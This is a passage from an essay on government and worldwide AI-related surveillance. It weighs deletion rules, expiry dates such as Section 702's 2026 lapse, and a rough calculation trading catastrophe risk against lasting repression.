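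Nobody can prove that a deleted file has no hidden copy. Auditors check deletion in the bank-transfer programme, but the Commission still found gaps in the rules for data that analysts had taken out of the system. Medine's board unanimously wanted phone records deleted after three years instead of five, according to *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board report says NSA bulk metadata collection*. A shorter period limits the damage, but it still relies on trusting whoever holds the records to delete them. A power meter that takes two readings a second is safer because it never holds the sensitive data.

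**Expiry dates.** The phone programme's short renewal periods did little to restrain it, because the people renewing it in secret had no reason to stop. Section 702 had a public deadline. Congress extended it by 10 days and then by 45, The Washington Times (2026) reported, and the power lapsed on 12 June 2026. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) attributed the lapse to President Trump's attempt to tie renewal to a voting bill, and warned that it might be temporary. An expiry date can therefore end a surveillance power even if lawmakers have not judged it excessive.

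Governments also come to depend on what they collect. Officials say more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, according to NPR's *A key US spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026). An AI monitoring network that proved useful to intelligence agencies would also be hard to give up. If its sensors worked only while rival governments kept renewing their keys, no single government could keep the network running alone.

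A rule that lets officials use the data for any lawful purpose would protect very little, because the government can influence what counts as lawful, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

### Repression or catastrophe

People who would accept extensive monitoring point out that people living under surveillance sometimes regain their freedom, which the dead cannot do. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records, and East Germany's secret police collapsed with the state in 1989. They also argue that limited monitoring now protects freedom later, because a catastrophe could destroy liberty by frightening voters into accepting far harsher controls than anyone proposes today.

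Their opponents reply that AI could make repression last much longer than in the past. East Germany needed about 91,000 full-time officers and even more informants to watch some 16 million people. Such a system can fail when its staff stop obeying. Software that reads everybody's messages needs far fewer staff and can't refuse an order. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that totalitarian states have also been vulnerable to the example of freer countries, which a worldwide dictatorship would not face. Bostrom's panopticon could in principle leave dissidents nowhere to organise or flee.

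A rough calculation shows where the two sides differ. Suppose worldwide content monitoring halves the yearly risk of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people, from 1% to 0.5%. That would save an average of 50,000 lives a year. Suppose the monitoring also has a 0.1% chance each year of turning into a lasting dictatorship over all eight billion people. That would put an average of eight million people a year under permanent repression, or 160 for every life saved.

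If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the same monitoring would save 40 million lives a year on average, or five for each person it exposes to repression. This is one reason people who expect superintelligence to cause human extinction accept measures that seem extreme to people who mainly fear terrorism. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, and some people would refuse to trade lives against freedom at any ratio.

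The case against worldwide content monitoring doesn't depend entirely on that choice. It is generous to assume that such a system would halve the risk, because most of its alarms would be false and a capable attacker could avoid it by using an unmonitored machine. If it prevented a tenth as many catastrophes, the figure of 160 would rise to 1,600. Monitoring large facilities reveals much less about individuals, so a dictator would gain less from taking over the system. It could therefore be worthwhile even if it prevented far fewer deaths, provided that its equipment couldn't be used to read content.

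Timing also matters. The American phone programme began soon after an attack and lasted about fourteen years. Governments that negotiate an AI monitoring system before a catastrophe have time to let rivals inspect the equipment and to decide who will hold the keys.
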